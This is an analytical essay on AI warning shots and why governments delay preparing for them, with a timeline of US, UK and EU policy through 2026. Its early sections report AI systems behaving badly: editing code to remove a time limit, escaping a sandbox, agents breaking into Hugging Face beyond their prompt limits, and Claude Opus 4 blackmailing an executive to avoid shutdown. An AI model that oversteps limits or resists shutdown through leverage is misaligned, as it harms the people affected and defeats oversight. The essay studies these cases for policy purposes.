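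Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a New York Times reporter in early 2023 that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage. It threatened to kill other users or report them to the police. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, treated the behaviour as a bug that engineers could patch, and other people found it funny because a chatbot could not carry out its threats. The patches calmed Bing down, but according to *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, similar personas later appeared in Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been tuned for conversation. Gwern suspects that these models picked up the character from Sydney transcripts on the web. His evidence is users' anecdotes, and a model that has read about Sydney may just be imitating it on request.

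The other reason for laughing in 2023, that Sydney could not contact anyone, has held up less well. The people who laughed were right about Sydney, but their reason depended on what chatbots could do that year. By 2026, an Anthropic model was able to send a false murder tip to a police website.

Alexander examined two cases from 2024 in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. In the first, the Japanese start-up Sakana had built an "AI scientist" that ran computer experiments and wrote papers about them. When it ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the time limit, and people online said it had gone rogue. Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had looked into it closely, gave a more ordinary explanation. The system's coding tool worked by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model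 removed the limit, and nobody had tried to stop it from changing its own code.

Koppel's explanation still looks right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because it means that a system told to clear errors may also clear a safety limit that shows up as an error. A developer would want to know that even if the system had no desires.

The second case involved OpenAI's o1 model, codenamed Strawberry. In a test before its release, OpenAI asked it to break into a protected file, but had set up the sandbox wrongly, so the file was out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the host system and used it to start a new sandbox that contained the file. OpenAI called this benign and the sort of troubleshooting it would expect, but noted that it also had elements of "power seeking". Alexander was not very impressed, because OpenAI had asked the model to hack, had not told it to leave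 the test system alone, and had left that system easy to break into. The model could solve some hacking exercises at high-school level, but none at college level.

The July 2026 break-in closely resembled this test, except that the prompt set limits and agents knowingly went beyond them. So within two years, the excuse that nobody had told the system not to do it no longer applied. The criticism that OpenAI had botched the setup was true in 2024 and, at least in large part, again in 2026. But by then the problem had recurred, so the criticism was a weaker reason for calm.

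The best-known case of 2025 was a blackmail test by Anthropic. A model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, and leading models from several other companies did so in roughly 80 percent or more. Anthropic had written the scenario so that gentler options were unlikely to work, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

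*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the usual reasons for dismissing results like this one: the behaviour was rare, the scenario was contrived, or the model was playing a role. The first does not fit a rate of 96 percent, but the other two are reasonable. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) made these two objections more carefully in a critique of research on AI "scheming" in general. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, whose researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human meanings into them. They asked for clear hypotheses, proper control conditions and more caution with words such as "intends".

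Much of this criticism has held up. The July investigators gave a similar warning about their own anecdotes, and none of the 2026 incidents described above involved blackmail. The role-play explanation is weaker. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it had written that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent where it had written that it was a test. What a model writes about its beliefs is weak evidence, but if the model misbehaved only because it had recognised a game, one would expect the opposite pattern. The argument that the victims were imaginary also can't apply to the July break-in, because Hugging Face is a real company.

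Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten in 2024 that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". In 2010, he wrote, people could easily say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to users, act against its creators' wishes, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done a version of each, and each version was boring once someone explained it.

It is reasonable to change a standard after learning something new. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, fooled some of its users with simple tricks, and it would have been silly to keep conversation as the test of intelligence after that. But people should write down the new standard before the next incident, and they seldom do. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky recalled asking a panel of AI experts at a conference to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two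 years. The panel had just agreed that human-level AI was far off, but after a silence it gave only two hesitant answers.

### Adding the incidents together

A small calculation shows how much difference it makes to start afresh after each incident. Suppose a government body puts the chance that a serious danger is real at 5 percent and will prepare once that figure reaches 30 percent. Suppose too that each alarming incident, after all fair criticism, is still twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Each incident then doubles the odds. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19, so one incident raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 percent.

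| Incidents counted together | Odds that the danger is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Two | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Three | 8 to 19 | 29.6% |
| Four | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Five | 32 to 19 | 63% |

If the body carries its estimate forward from one incident to the next, it is just short of its threshold after three incidents and passes it after the fourth. If it returns to 5 percent after each incident, its estimate reaches 9.5 percent five times and it never acts. Its staff judged each of the five incidents correctly, but between incidents they mistakenly treated weakened evidence as worthless.

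Explaining an incident completely cancels its value as evidence of a danger only if the incident, as explained, would be just as likely without that danger. An explanation that an employee faked the log would usually meet that test. If the explanation is that the training rewarded cheating, the incident still counts as evidence, because widespread rewards for cheating are part of what people are worried about. This is easy to miss because a good explanation feels as if it settles the matter. Koppel explained why Sakana's system had removed its time limit, and many readers would then dismiss the incident.

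A sceptic can reply that the incidents are not separate pieces of evidence. OpenAI's agents misused the same package server in May, June and July 2026, so those episodes shouldn't count as three. Anthropic blamed its three intrusions on a single misconfiguration. If five incidents are worth only two independent ones, the odds double only twice and the probability is 17 percent. By its own threshold, the body would then be right to wait.

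Under these assumptions, reaching 30 percent takes as much evidence as slightly more than three independent incidents would provide. The two sides therefore disagree about whether five incidents provide as much evidence as two independent ones or a little over three. Investigators can help settle this by checking whether the incidents had the same developer, the same outside evaluator or the same fault in the test, and whether anyone found the behaviour without knowing that others had. The unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests count for more as independent evidence than another episode on OpenAI's server would.

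The sceptic can also question whether each incident doubles the odds. If each multiplies them by only one and a half, five independent incidents raise the probability to just under 29 percent, and the body still doesn't act. Reassuring evidence counts too. A long stretch of trouble-free use that would be half as likely if the danger were real cancels one incident that doubles the odds. Adding up the evidence doesn't always give an alarming answer, and someone who counts five retellings of one event as five events will overestimate the danger.

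The figures here are invented, and no government keeps its beliefs in this form. The threshold would be lower for a cheap measure than for an expensive one. Even without exact numbers, an official can write down how worried she is after one incident and start from that level of worry when the next one happens.

### Getting used to it

The calculation assumes that each incident is at least a little worrying. But people sometimes treat an incident they have survived as evidence of safety. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers came to do this before the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

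Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of these rings, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, examined the damage, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal, and classed the risk as acceptable. Later flights brought more damage and more reviews, and each safe return seemed to confirm the previous analysis. The engineers came to expect damage that would have shocked them before the first flight.

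Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. By her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed their own analyses, and she rejected the popular story that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The procedures did not stop the launches even when the evidence got worse. In 1985, after gas had reached and eroded a backup ring, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, but its managers then waived it for one flight after another.

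The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. They suspected that cold made the rings too stiff to seal, but they couldn't prove it, partly because there had been damage on a warm day too. The presidential commission on the accident later compared the temperatures of all the earlier flights, including those without damage. All four flights with joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or colder had damaged rings, whereas only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or warmer did. The pattern was hard to see in the damaged flights alone. *Profitable Panic* was right that any count of AI incidents should include uneventful cases, but including them can reveal a danger as well as allay fears of one.

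If Anyone Builds It cites NASA as an organisation that learns. After a fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line and changed the spacecraft. The page argues that AI companies can't trace bad behaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The Challenger disaster suggests that being able to inspect the part isn't enough. Engineers had examined eroded O-rings from earlier flights, but those flights were only near misses, which put much less pressure on NASA than the three Apollo deaths had.

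The comparison with AI has limits. Accepting an anomaly can be reasonable. The shuttle flew with many known faults, most of which never caused an accident, and it would hardly have flown at all if NASA had grounded it for every anomaly. In the O-ring case, people also took a series of safe flights, mostly in mild weather, as reassurance about a launch in much colder conditions.

OpenAI came close to this pattern in June 2026, when staff let the hacking test continue after agents had misused the package server for weeks without serious consequences. Governments and the public can also get used to incidents. Astral Codex Ten imagined a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to hack their way out of their computers, and leaves the problem to the cybersecurity department. If Anyone Builds It predicted in 2025 that the next, slightly more determined escape attempt would not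 be news.

The July break-in made the news, which counts against both predictions. People had been reading about escapes in laboratory tests for two years, and they still reacted when the victim was a real company. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander was more hopeful than he had been in 2024. He wrote that most people refuse to believe in an obvious problem until it happens, but then start to pay attention. The public's response to a second break-in of the same size would be a better test of habituation.

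### One more year

Even someone who remembers every incident and has not become used to them can find a reason to wait. Alexander discusses one in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, though he is writing about slowing AI development, a much larger step than preparation. In 2023 some people argued that a pause should come late, when AI would be good enough to help with safety research and even six months would be valuable. Alexander thinks they were right and that this time has come. Next year's AI would be more helpful still, but he replies that this consideration "always argues for waiting a year", and eventually it will be too late. He does not think it is too late yet, but he worries that countries and companies will take a long time to coordinate a slowdown, so they have to begin well before they need it.

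A reason that holds every year isn't necessarily a bad one. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before each roll, you should expect to need twenty more, and that estimate is correct every time, even just before the 1 appears. Similarly, an official who says every January that a disaster is unlikely that year may be right each time.

The official can't treat ten such judgments as a judgment about the decade. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent a year, as with the die, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40 percent. And if the benefits and risks of waiting stay the same from year to year, whoever waits this year should also wait every year after. In practice, they have decided never to prepare. That could be defensible for a remote danger, but people would argue about it differently if its supporters described it as a decision never to prepare.

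Alexander's argument doesn't work against reasons for waiting that expire. An inquiry due to report in March is a reason to wait only until the report is published. Anyone asking for another year should therefore be able to say what they expect to know by the end of it. "AI will be better by then" doesn't expire while AI keeps improving, and "we will have better evidence" may not either, if every new incident starts a fresh dispute about the facts.

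The argument also depends on what is being delayed. A pause is hard to organise and may be impossible to repeat, so if it is used too early, it might not be available later. The people who wanted to save it in 2023 had a serious point. By contrast, a government that hires inspectors and introduces reporting duties a year early still has both a year later. Starting early costs a year's salaries and may mean rewriting some rules. Someone could therefore consistently want to postpone a pause and hire the inspectors now.

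Alexander's argument also doesn't establish when to act. "At some point it will be too late" was as true in 1960 as it is today, but it would have been a poor reason to negotiate an AI treaty then. Setting a date requires estimating the lead time and the deadline.

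## Why do governments put off preparing even when they accept a warning?

In September 2026, after a run of grim warnings from AI industry leaders, Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the US House, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". Yet WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber of Congress from January. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that AI was serious and had to be safe, but told the companies to regulate themselves. Neither man disputed the warnings. Research on disasters and lawmaking offers several explanations for this kind of delay.

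### What voters reward

Politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to spend money where voters will notice it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward a president's party for spending on disaster preparedness as well as on relief. For more than 3,000 counties, they combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. Relief meant money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness meant money spent beforehand, such as on flood defences and earthquake planning.

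Healy and Malhotra looked at changes within each county over time, after allowing for national swings. They didn't simply compare counties with each other because a county on the Florida coast gets more hurricanes and more aid than one in Ohio, and may vote differently for unrelated reasons. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in that county. By their estimate, $27,000 of relief bought one vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

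Preparedness spending did reduce damage. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.1 percent, or roughly $49 million. Each dollar therefore prevented a little over $7 of damage within four years. To include later savings, Healy and Malhotra assumed that the protection wears out by 6 percent a year, and they discounted the savings by another 4 percent a year because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Together these reduce the value of the savings by about a third for every four-year cycle, including the first. Over all cycles, each dollar spent prevents damage worth about $15.

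This estimate is imprecise. The margin of error on the $7 runs from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than a dollar. The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably do less good. Applying the figure to AI would be a mistake, because nobody has decades of damage records for AI, and a dollar spent on inspectors could save far more than $15 or nothing at all.

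Healy and Malhotra found that, on average, the government spent more on relief when a county suffered more damage, but did not spend more on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, it spent a year about $3 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Disaster relief won votes for presidents when the money went directly to individuals, but not when it paid local governments to clear debris. Timing mattered less. Relief from earlier in a president's term won about as many votes as relief in the election year, so the data don't support the obvious explanation that voters have short memories. This is discouraging for AI policy, because a reporting duty or a team of inspectors doesn't pay voters directly.

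*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't value preparation. Its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults explained the difference between prevention and relief and noted that more spending might mean higher taxes. Asked which should have priority, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent relief. Most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government also chose prevention. Reading arguments for relief hardly narrowed the gap. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

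Both findings could be true, because survey respondents learned about a choice they rarely hear about otherwise, and voters can't reward spending they don't know about. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Some governments may therefore put off preparing because they have misread the public, and a politician who publicised her preparations might gain from them. The earlier data provide weak evidence for this. In the late 1990s the federal government gave preparedness grants to 57 communities under a programme that involved local businesses and leaders. From 1996 to 2000 the Democrats, who held the White House, did slightly better in those counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other reasons.

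Officials could misread public opinion on AI in the same way. Very few people name AI as the country's main problem, so officials could easily conclude that nobody would thank them for preparing.

### Successful preparation leaves nothing to see

Another reason preparedness wins so few votes may be that a flooded family can see a relief payment, but nobody can see the flood that a levee prevented. Healy and Malhotra suggest this explanation but did not test it.

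From the outside, a disaster that someone prevented looks like a false alarm. If government inspectors had made OpenAI shut down its leaky package server in June 2026, there would have been no break-in at Hugging Face in July and no headlines. OpenAI might have complained about the expense, and a critic could have called the inspectors a waste of money because no AI system had ever broken into another company. The official who sent them would get little credit if she was right and some blame if she was wrong. If she did nothing and a break-in followed, she could at least say that nobody saw it coming.

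One remedy is for inspectors to publish the faults they find, so that their work has visible results even in a year without incidents. This only works if they find faults that outsiders can recognise as serious.

Public support for preparation may fade quickly even after a disaster that everybody saw. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The second question allowed only one answer, so the real drop was probably smaller. Support may fade even faster after the July break-in, because most people who read about it had lost nothing, while the people of New Orleans had seen their own city flood.

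### Attention without an agreed plan

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why some alarming events change policy and most don't. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes it as requiring three conditions at the same time: people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is available, and politicians have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. A "window of opportunity" then opens, but most windows close before anyone has used them.

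Attention can shift to a new problem overnight, but a policy proposal takes much longer to develop, because specialists, officials and interest groups have to revise it until it is technically sound, affordable and acceptable to the people who will vote on it. If they start only after an incident, the public has usually moved on before they finish. Kingdon therefore thought that successful advocates prepare a proposal first and then wait for a problem to attach it to.

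If this account is right, a government will respond to an AI incident by passing whatever bill is already drafted, even if it has little to do with what happened, and will pass nothing if no bill is ready. Events in the autumn of 2026 came close to this. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on the cost of electricity. That measure would not have addressed sandboxes.

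Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that the type of disaster makes a large difference. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did highly visible damage, and the outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to less policy change. People couldn't see its effects, and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland wrote that the outcome also depends on how well organised the concerned groups are.

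On this view, the July break-in was a weak focusing event. Stolen credentials and copied code don't make memorable photographs, and the specialists disagreed in public about what had happened. An AI system that shut down a hospital would probably have more effect. But Birkland's work does not imply that good rules would follow. People might blame the hospital's old computers and demand new ones.

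In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. At first, only experts worry about the problem. Then an alarming event makes the public notice it, and people are enthusiastic about solving it quickly. When they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, they get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. Downs expected this pattern where most people do not suffer from the problem themselves and where its causes also benefit many people or a powerful few. Both conditions currently apply to AI.

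However, he thought the organisations and programmes set up while people are interested usually survive afterwards. He would expect an inspectorate founded in the first few months after an AI incident to outlast public interest, but a half-written bill to be forgotten. He also thought an issue that has been through the cycle once can recapture attention more easily. This may have happened in 2026. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in in July, but the burst of urgency WYSO described in Congress came eight weeks later, after the warnings from industry leaders.

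These theories are better at explaining events afterwards than at forecasting them, because someone applying them can conclude that the window was open if a law passes and that something was missing if it doesn't. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether Kingdon's framework is too flexible a metaphor to test precisely. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields. The theories are still useful as a list of things to check. In the case of Congress, attention was present in September 2026, so the next things to check are the proposals and the politics.

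Congress had proposals but had not agreed on one. A bipartisan House task force had reported in 2024, and two representatives, one from each party, had published a comprehensive plan earlier in 2026. WYSO reported that party leaders greeted these efforts "with a shrug". The hardest dispute was over whether federal rules should override state ones. The Trump administration and House Republican leaders wanted them to, partly because companies complain about having to follow fifty sets of rules. Many Democrats, and Republicans who favour states' rights, were opposed. A member of Congress could be very frightened by the July break-in and still vote against a bill because it overrode her own state's law.

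There was also very little time, because most members were about to leave Washington until after the election. Democrats had an obvious reason to wait, since if they won a chamber they could get a bill closer to what they wanted. Unlike "AI will be better next year", that reason expires once the election is over, though a party that loses can use it again to wait for the next one.

Congressional committees can add to the delay. A bill on AI agents might touch on commerce, national security and the courts, so several committees could claim jurisdiction, and their members have little reason to give it up. Kingdon noticed that rival bodies sometimes block one another, but sometimes one hurries to act before another does. The dispute between the federal government and the states had a little of both, because states such as Texas, Florida and Utah passed their own rules while Congress argued.

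Much of this is specific to the United States, where many people can block a bill. In Britain, one party can control both the government and Parliament, so a government that accepts a warning and has a proposal ready can usually pass it. Political deadlock is therefore a weaker excuse for delay there.

### Waiting for China, and for the companies

Two countries may both be safer if they slow down their AI development, but if each fears falling behind by going first, each will wait for the other, even if both fully accept the danger. Johnson used this argument in September when he said the United States could not have a moratorium because it would "lose our edge to China".

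Competition with China is a serious objection to a moratorium but a much weaker one to preparation. A rule that developers must report escapes from their sandboxes would cause them some paperwork and embarrassment, but it is hard to see how it would help China overtake anyone. A country would also benefit from hiring inspectors or strengthening its hospitals' computer systems even if its rival did nothing. But politicians and companies often apply the argument to regulation in general. The Seattle Times' *As AI booms, lawmakers struggle to understand the technology*, published in 2023, reported that companies had long told Congress that competition with China called for few roadblocks. The European Union had proposed its AI law two years earlier, without waiting for the United States or China.

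Officials also depend on the companies for knowledge. In 2023 Jay Obernolte was the only member of Congress with a master's degree in AI, and he told the newspaper that most of his colleagues did not know what AI was. Another member, Donald Beyer, had started taking evening classes. Obernolte thought that legislators had to agree on the dangers before they regulated anything, and that this required a deep understanding of the technology. But the technology changes faster than most legislators can learn about it, so those who wait until they understand it may wait forever. They can require a company to report an accident without such understanding. Obernolte did eventually act, and wrote the 2026 plan with one co-author.

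Legislators who don't understand AI can hire an expert, but it is harder to make up for a lack of facts. After the July break-in, most of the important evidence was on OpenAI's computers, and the outside investigators saw what OpenAI chose to show them during six days. A government that wants to know whether it needs inspection powers may therefore have to ask the company it would inspect. It could avoid this by passing a narrow law that gives it access to the records after an incident, before it decides on anything more ambitious.

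Finally, a voluntary promise can relieve the pressure for a binding rule. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had said they would support independent watchdogs to assess how they develop AI. Johnson argued that the companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". A legislator can cite such a promise to worried voters and avoid casting a vote that annoys anybody. The companies can also back out of a promise more easily than they can avoid complying with a law.

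It is unclear how much difference this makes. Johnson might have opposed a law anyway, in which case the promises only gave him a nicer way to say so. Promises can also make a law easier to pass. If two large companies have let watchdogs in for a year without harm, others will find it harder to claim that the idea is unworkable, and the two companies may even want their competitors to face the same burden.

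### Do incidents help only those who prepared for them?

Some people who want stronger rules hope that a bad enough incident will win support for them. The founder of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, compares these people to soldiers in a trench who comfort each other by dreaming of the cavalry. She thinks an incident persuades only people who already have some idea of what it would mean, and that how much campaigners gain from one will depend on the work they did beforehand.

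Her main example is herself. She had studied how hard linguists expected human language to be for a machine, so when she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she concluded that AI better than humans would arrive in her lifetime. Within months she had left her job and founded the group. Someone without that background might have enjoyed the chatbot and gone back to work. She wants campaigners to teach the public about AI risk in general instead of particular scenarios, because the real incident probably won't match any of them.

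Others who work on AI safety think the incident itself matters more. Governments are bad at acting on forecasts but respond all the time to things that have gone wrong, so advocates have an easier request to make after an incident than before one. Measures that had looked politically impossible, such as compulsory oversight or limits on releasing a model, can then become ordinary subjects for debate. People who hold this view also want to prepare, mainly by working out the response in advance, because a frightened government may choose a bad one.

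Both sides agree that an incident can get people to discuss a measure, and that earlier work affects whether people understand it and have a decent draft to consider. The sides disagree about how a campaigner should spend the next year. She should be talking to people on the street if the main obstacle is public understanding, or drafting with legislative staff if it is the lack of a workable measure.

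Kingdon's theory gives some support to preparing plans in advance, because an incident can draw attention without that work. But in September 2026 the issue had both attention and a comprehensive bipartisan plan, and party leaders still showed little interest. That counts against any simple claim that results depend on preparation. The plan lacked politicians who wanted to act on it, and public pressure might have changed that, which is a reason to campaign for it. The *Exxon Valdez* case fits both views, since years of argument about legislation came before the spill and the deadlock ended only after it. We would need to compare many incidents, with and without such groundwork, to tell which kind of work matters more.

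An incident can also push policy in a direction that campaigners dislike. If AI systems attack a power grid, many people will want better AI to defend it, and so may favour faster development. People who want a pause would consider the warning wasted, but those who mainly want preparation might be fairly content, because stronger defences are a form of preparation.

### How much of the delay can criticism explain?

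All of these causes would delay preparation even if nobody had ever corrected a report about an AI incident. Congress has also been slow to act on privacy, which is a familiar problem. In 2023, The Messenger's *Congress Is Falling Behind on AI* observed that the United States still had no national privacy law, although both parties supported the general idea.

The statements from September 2026 support the same conclusion. The reasons WYSO reported for not acting were China, the states, the calendar and a preference for self-regulation. Nobody in the article said the July break-in had been exaggerated. California's governor signed two AI bills in September, even though the critics' articles were as available in Sacramento as in Washington, so criticism of the incident was not enough to stop a government from acting. The bills may have been in progress before July, which would fit Kingdon's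 point about having proposals ready.

None of this proves that criticism is harmless. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, and criticism can work indirectly. If a correction makes an incident look silly, the public may lose interest in three weeks instead of eight, which leaves governments less time to act. A correction can also give politicians who were going to wait anyway a more respectable reason to wait.

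An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to say how much of the delay is due to criticism. Suppose a government prepares after an incident only if attention lasts long enough, a proposal is ready and the leaders want to act. A proposal is ready 40 percent of the time and the leaders are willing 25 percent of the time, independently of each other. If attention always lasted, the government would prepare after one incident in ten. If criticism cut attention short half the time, the government would prepare after one incident in twenty. Criticism would then halve the rate of preparation, which is a large effect, but without any criticism the government would still fail to prepare after nine incidents in ten.

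Someone who blames critics for a particular delay has to show that a proposal was ready and that leaders were willing to pass it until the criticism changed their minds. Internal memos or a sudden change in a legislator's position could show this. A speech that mentions the criticism is weaker evidence, because the speaker may have decided to wait long before reading it.

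## What have governments done after alarming AI incidents?

Governments have done more about AI since 2023 than the word "paralysis" suggests, but they had started much of it before the incidents that people now credit for it. The table sorts the main acts up to early December 2026 into five kinds: binding rules, information-gathering, voluntary promises, announced intentions and postponements. A binding rule is "in force" if a regulator or court can already enforce it, and "signed" if it is a law that may not have taken full effect. Information-gathering covers inquiries and hearings, while voluntary promises come from the companies. An announced intention changes nothing yet, and a postponement delays a proposed or promised measure.

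| When | What happened | Kind | Did the July 2026 break-in prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US Senate holds nine closed forums on AI | Information-gathering | No |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to US government tests before release | Voluntary promise | No |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a safety bill, SB 1047 | Postponement | No |
| January 2026 | California's later safety law, SB 53, takes effect | Binding rule in force | No |
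| May 2026 | UK government leaves its promised AI bill out of its programme | Postponement | No |
| Before July 16, 2026 | Illinois's governor signs an AI law | Binding rule (signed) | No |
| July 27, 2026 | EU delays its duties for high-risk uses of AI | Postponement | No |
| August 2, 2026 | EU can start fining makers of general-purpose models | Binding rule in force | No |
| August 2026 | House Democrats send OpenAI 23 questions | Information-gathering | Yes |
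| September 2026 | US House leaves for the elections without voting on the FRONTIER Act | Postponement | No, the draft is older |
| September 2026 | California's governor signs two more AI bills | Binding rule (signed) | Unclear |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary promise | Partly |
| September 30, 2026 | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Information-gathering | No |
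| September 30, 2026 | Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on hacking by AI agents | Information-gathering | Yes, with later incidents |
| November 2026 | Senate Democrats promise a comprehensive AI law | Announced intention | Partly |
| November 30, 2026 | UK prime minister proposes an international agreement | Announced intention | Other causes mattered more |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Binding rule (signed) | No |

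None of the binding rules began with the break-in, except possibly California's two September bills, whose origins are unclear. Its only clear results were questions, a hearing and some draft bills. That is a weak response, but five months is a short time to pass a law. The oil spill law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of March 1989 was not enacted until August 1990.

### Nine closed meetings

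Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who led the Senate in 2023, responded to the arrival of ChatGPT by inviting technology executives and other guests to nine "AI Insight Forums" that were closed to the public and the press. In 2024, a bipartisan working group he had formed published a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

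Little followed the Senate's closed-door forums on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, list bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data, all of which failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who campaign for AI regulation, partly blame the closed doors, arguing that without public hearings few people understood the proposals or why they mattered. Secrecy may have hurt, but it can't explain much of the failure on personal data, since Congress had been stuck on privacy long before the forums. A simpler problem was that nobody had said what the Senate would vote on after the forums, or when. Hickok and Rotenberg now want public hearings and a clear timetable for legislation.

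The House also kept revisiting who should handle AI. In February 2025, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led its bipartisan task force, told Axios (2025) that he wanted a select committee, a temporary committee devoted to one subject. Existing committees were resisting because they thought it would take over their work. That December, Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene even the task force, and the Democrats set up their own panel (MS NOW, *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*).

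### The FRONTIER Act and the states

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most comprehensive AI bill before Congress in September 2026. Their FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report AI incidents. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to July, while *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates it to June. Either way, a draft was circulating by June 4, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

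Three leading House Democrats rejected the draft that day, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer, 2026, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*). So its critics on the left thought it too weak before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the agents.

The most disputed provision would override state laws on AI development for three years. Opponents object that a weak federal rule would replace stronger state ones. This dispute also predates the break-in. In November 2025, a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed an attempt to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill. The White House then set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu.

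Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that by mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, didn't expect any proposal to be ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. John Thune, the majority leader, was still working on his own unpublished bill.

Trahan has since revised the provision to try to solve the problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and expand the reporting of safety incidents. Obernolte had not agreed to it. The change may therefore win over Democrats who disliked the first version but lose Obernolte, the Republican whose support made it bipartisan.

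### What Congress did because of the break-in

In an August 10 letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies because of the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. House Democrats also sent OpenAI 23 questions, with answers due by August 24. One was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). As the minority party, Democrats could only make requests, and putting the executives under oath would have required Johnson's cooperation.

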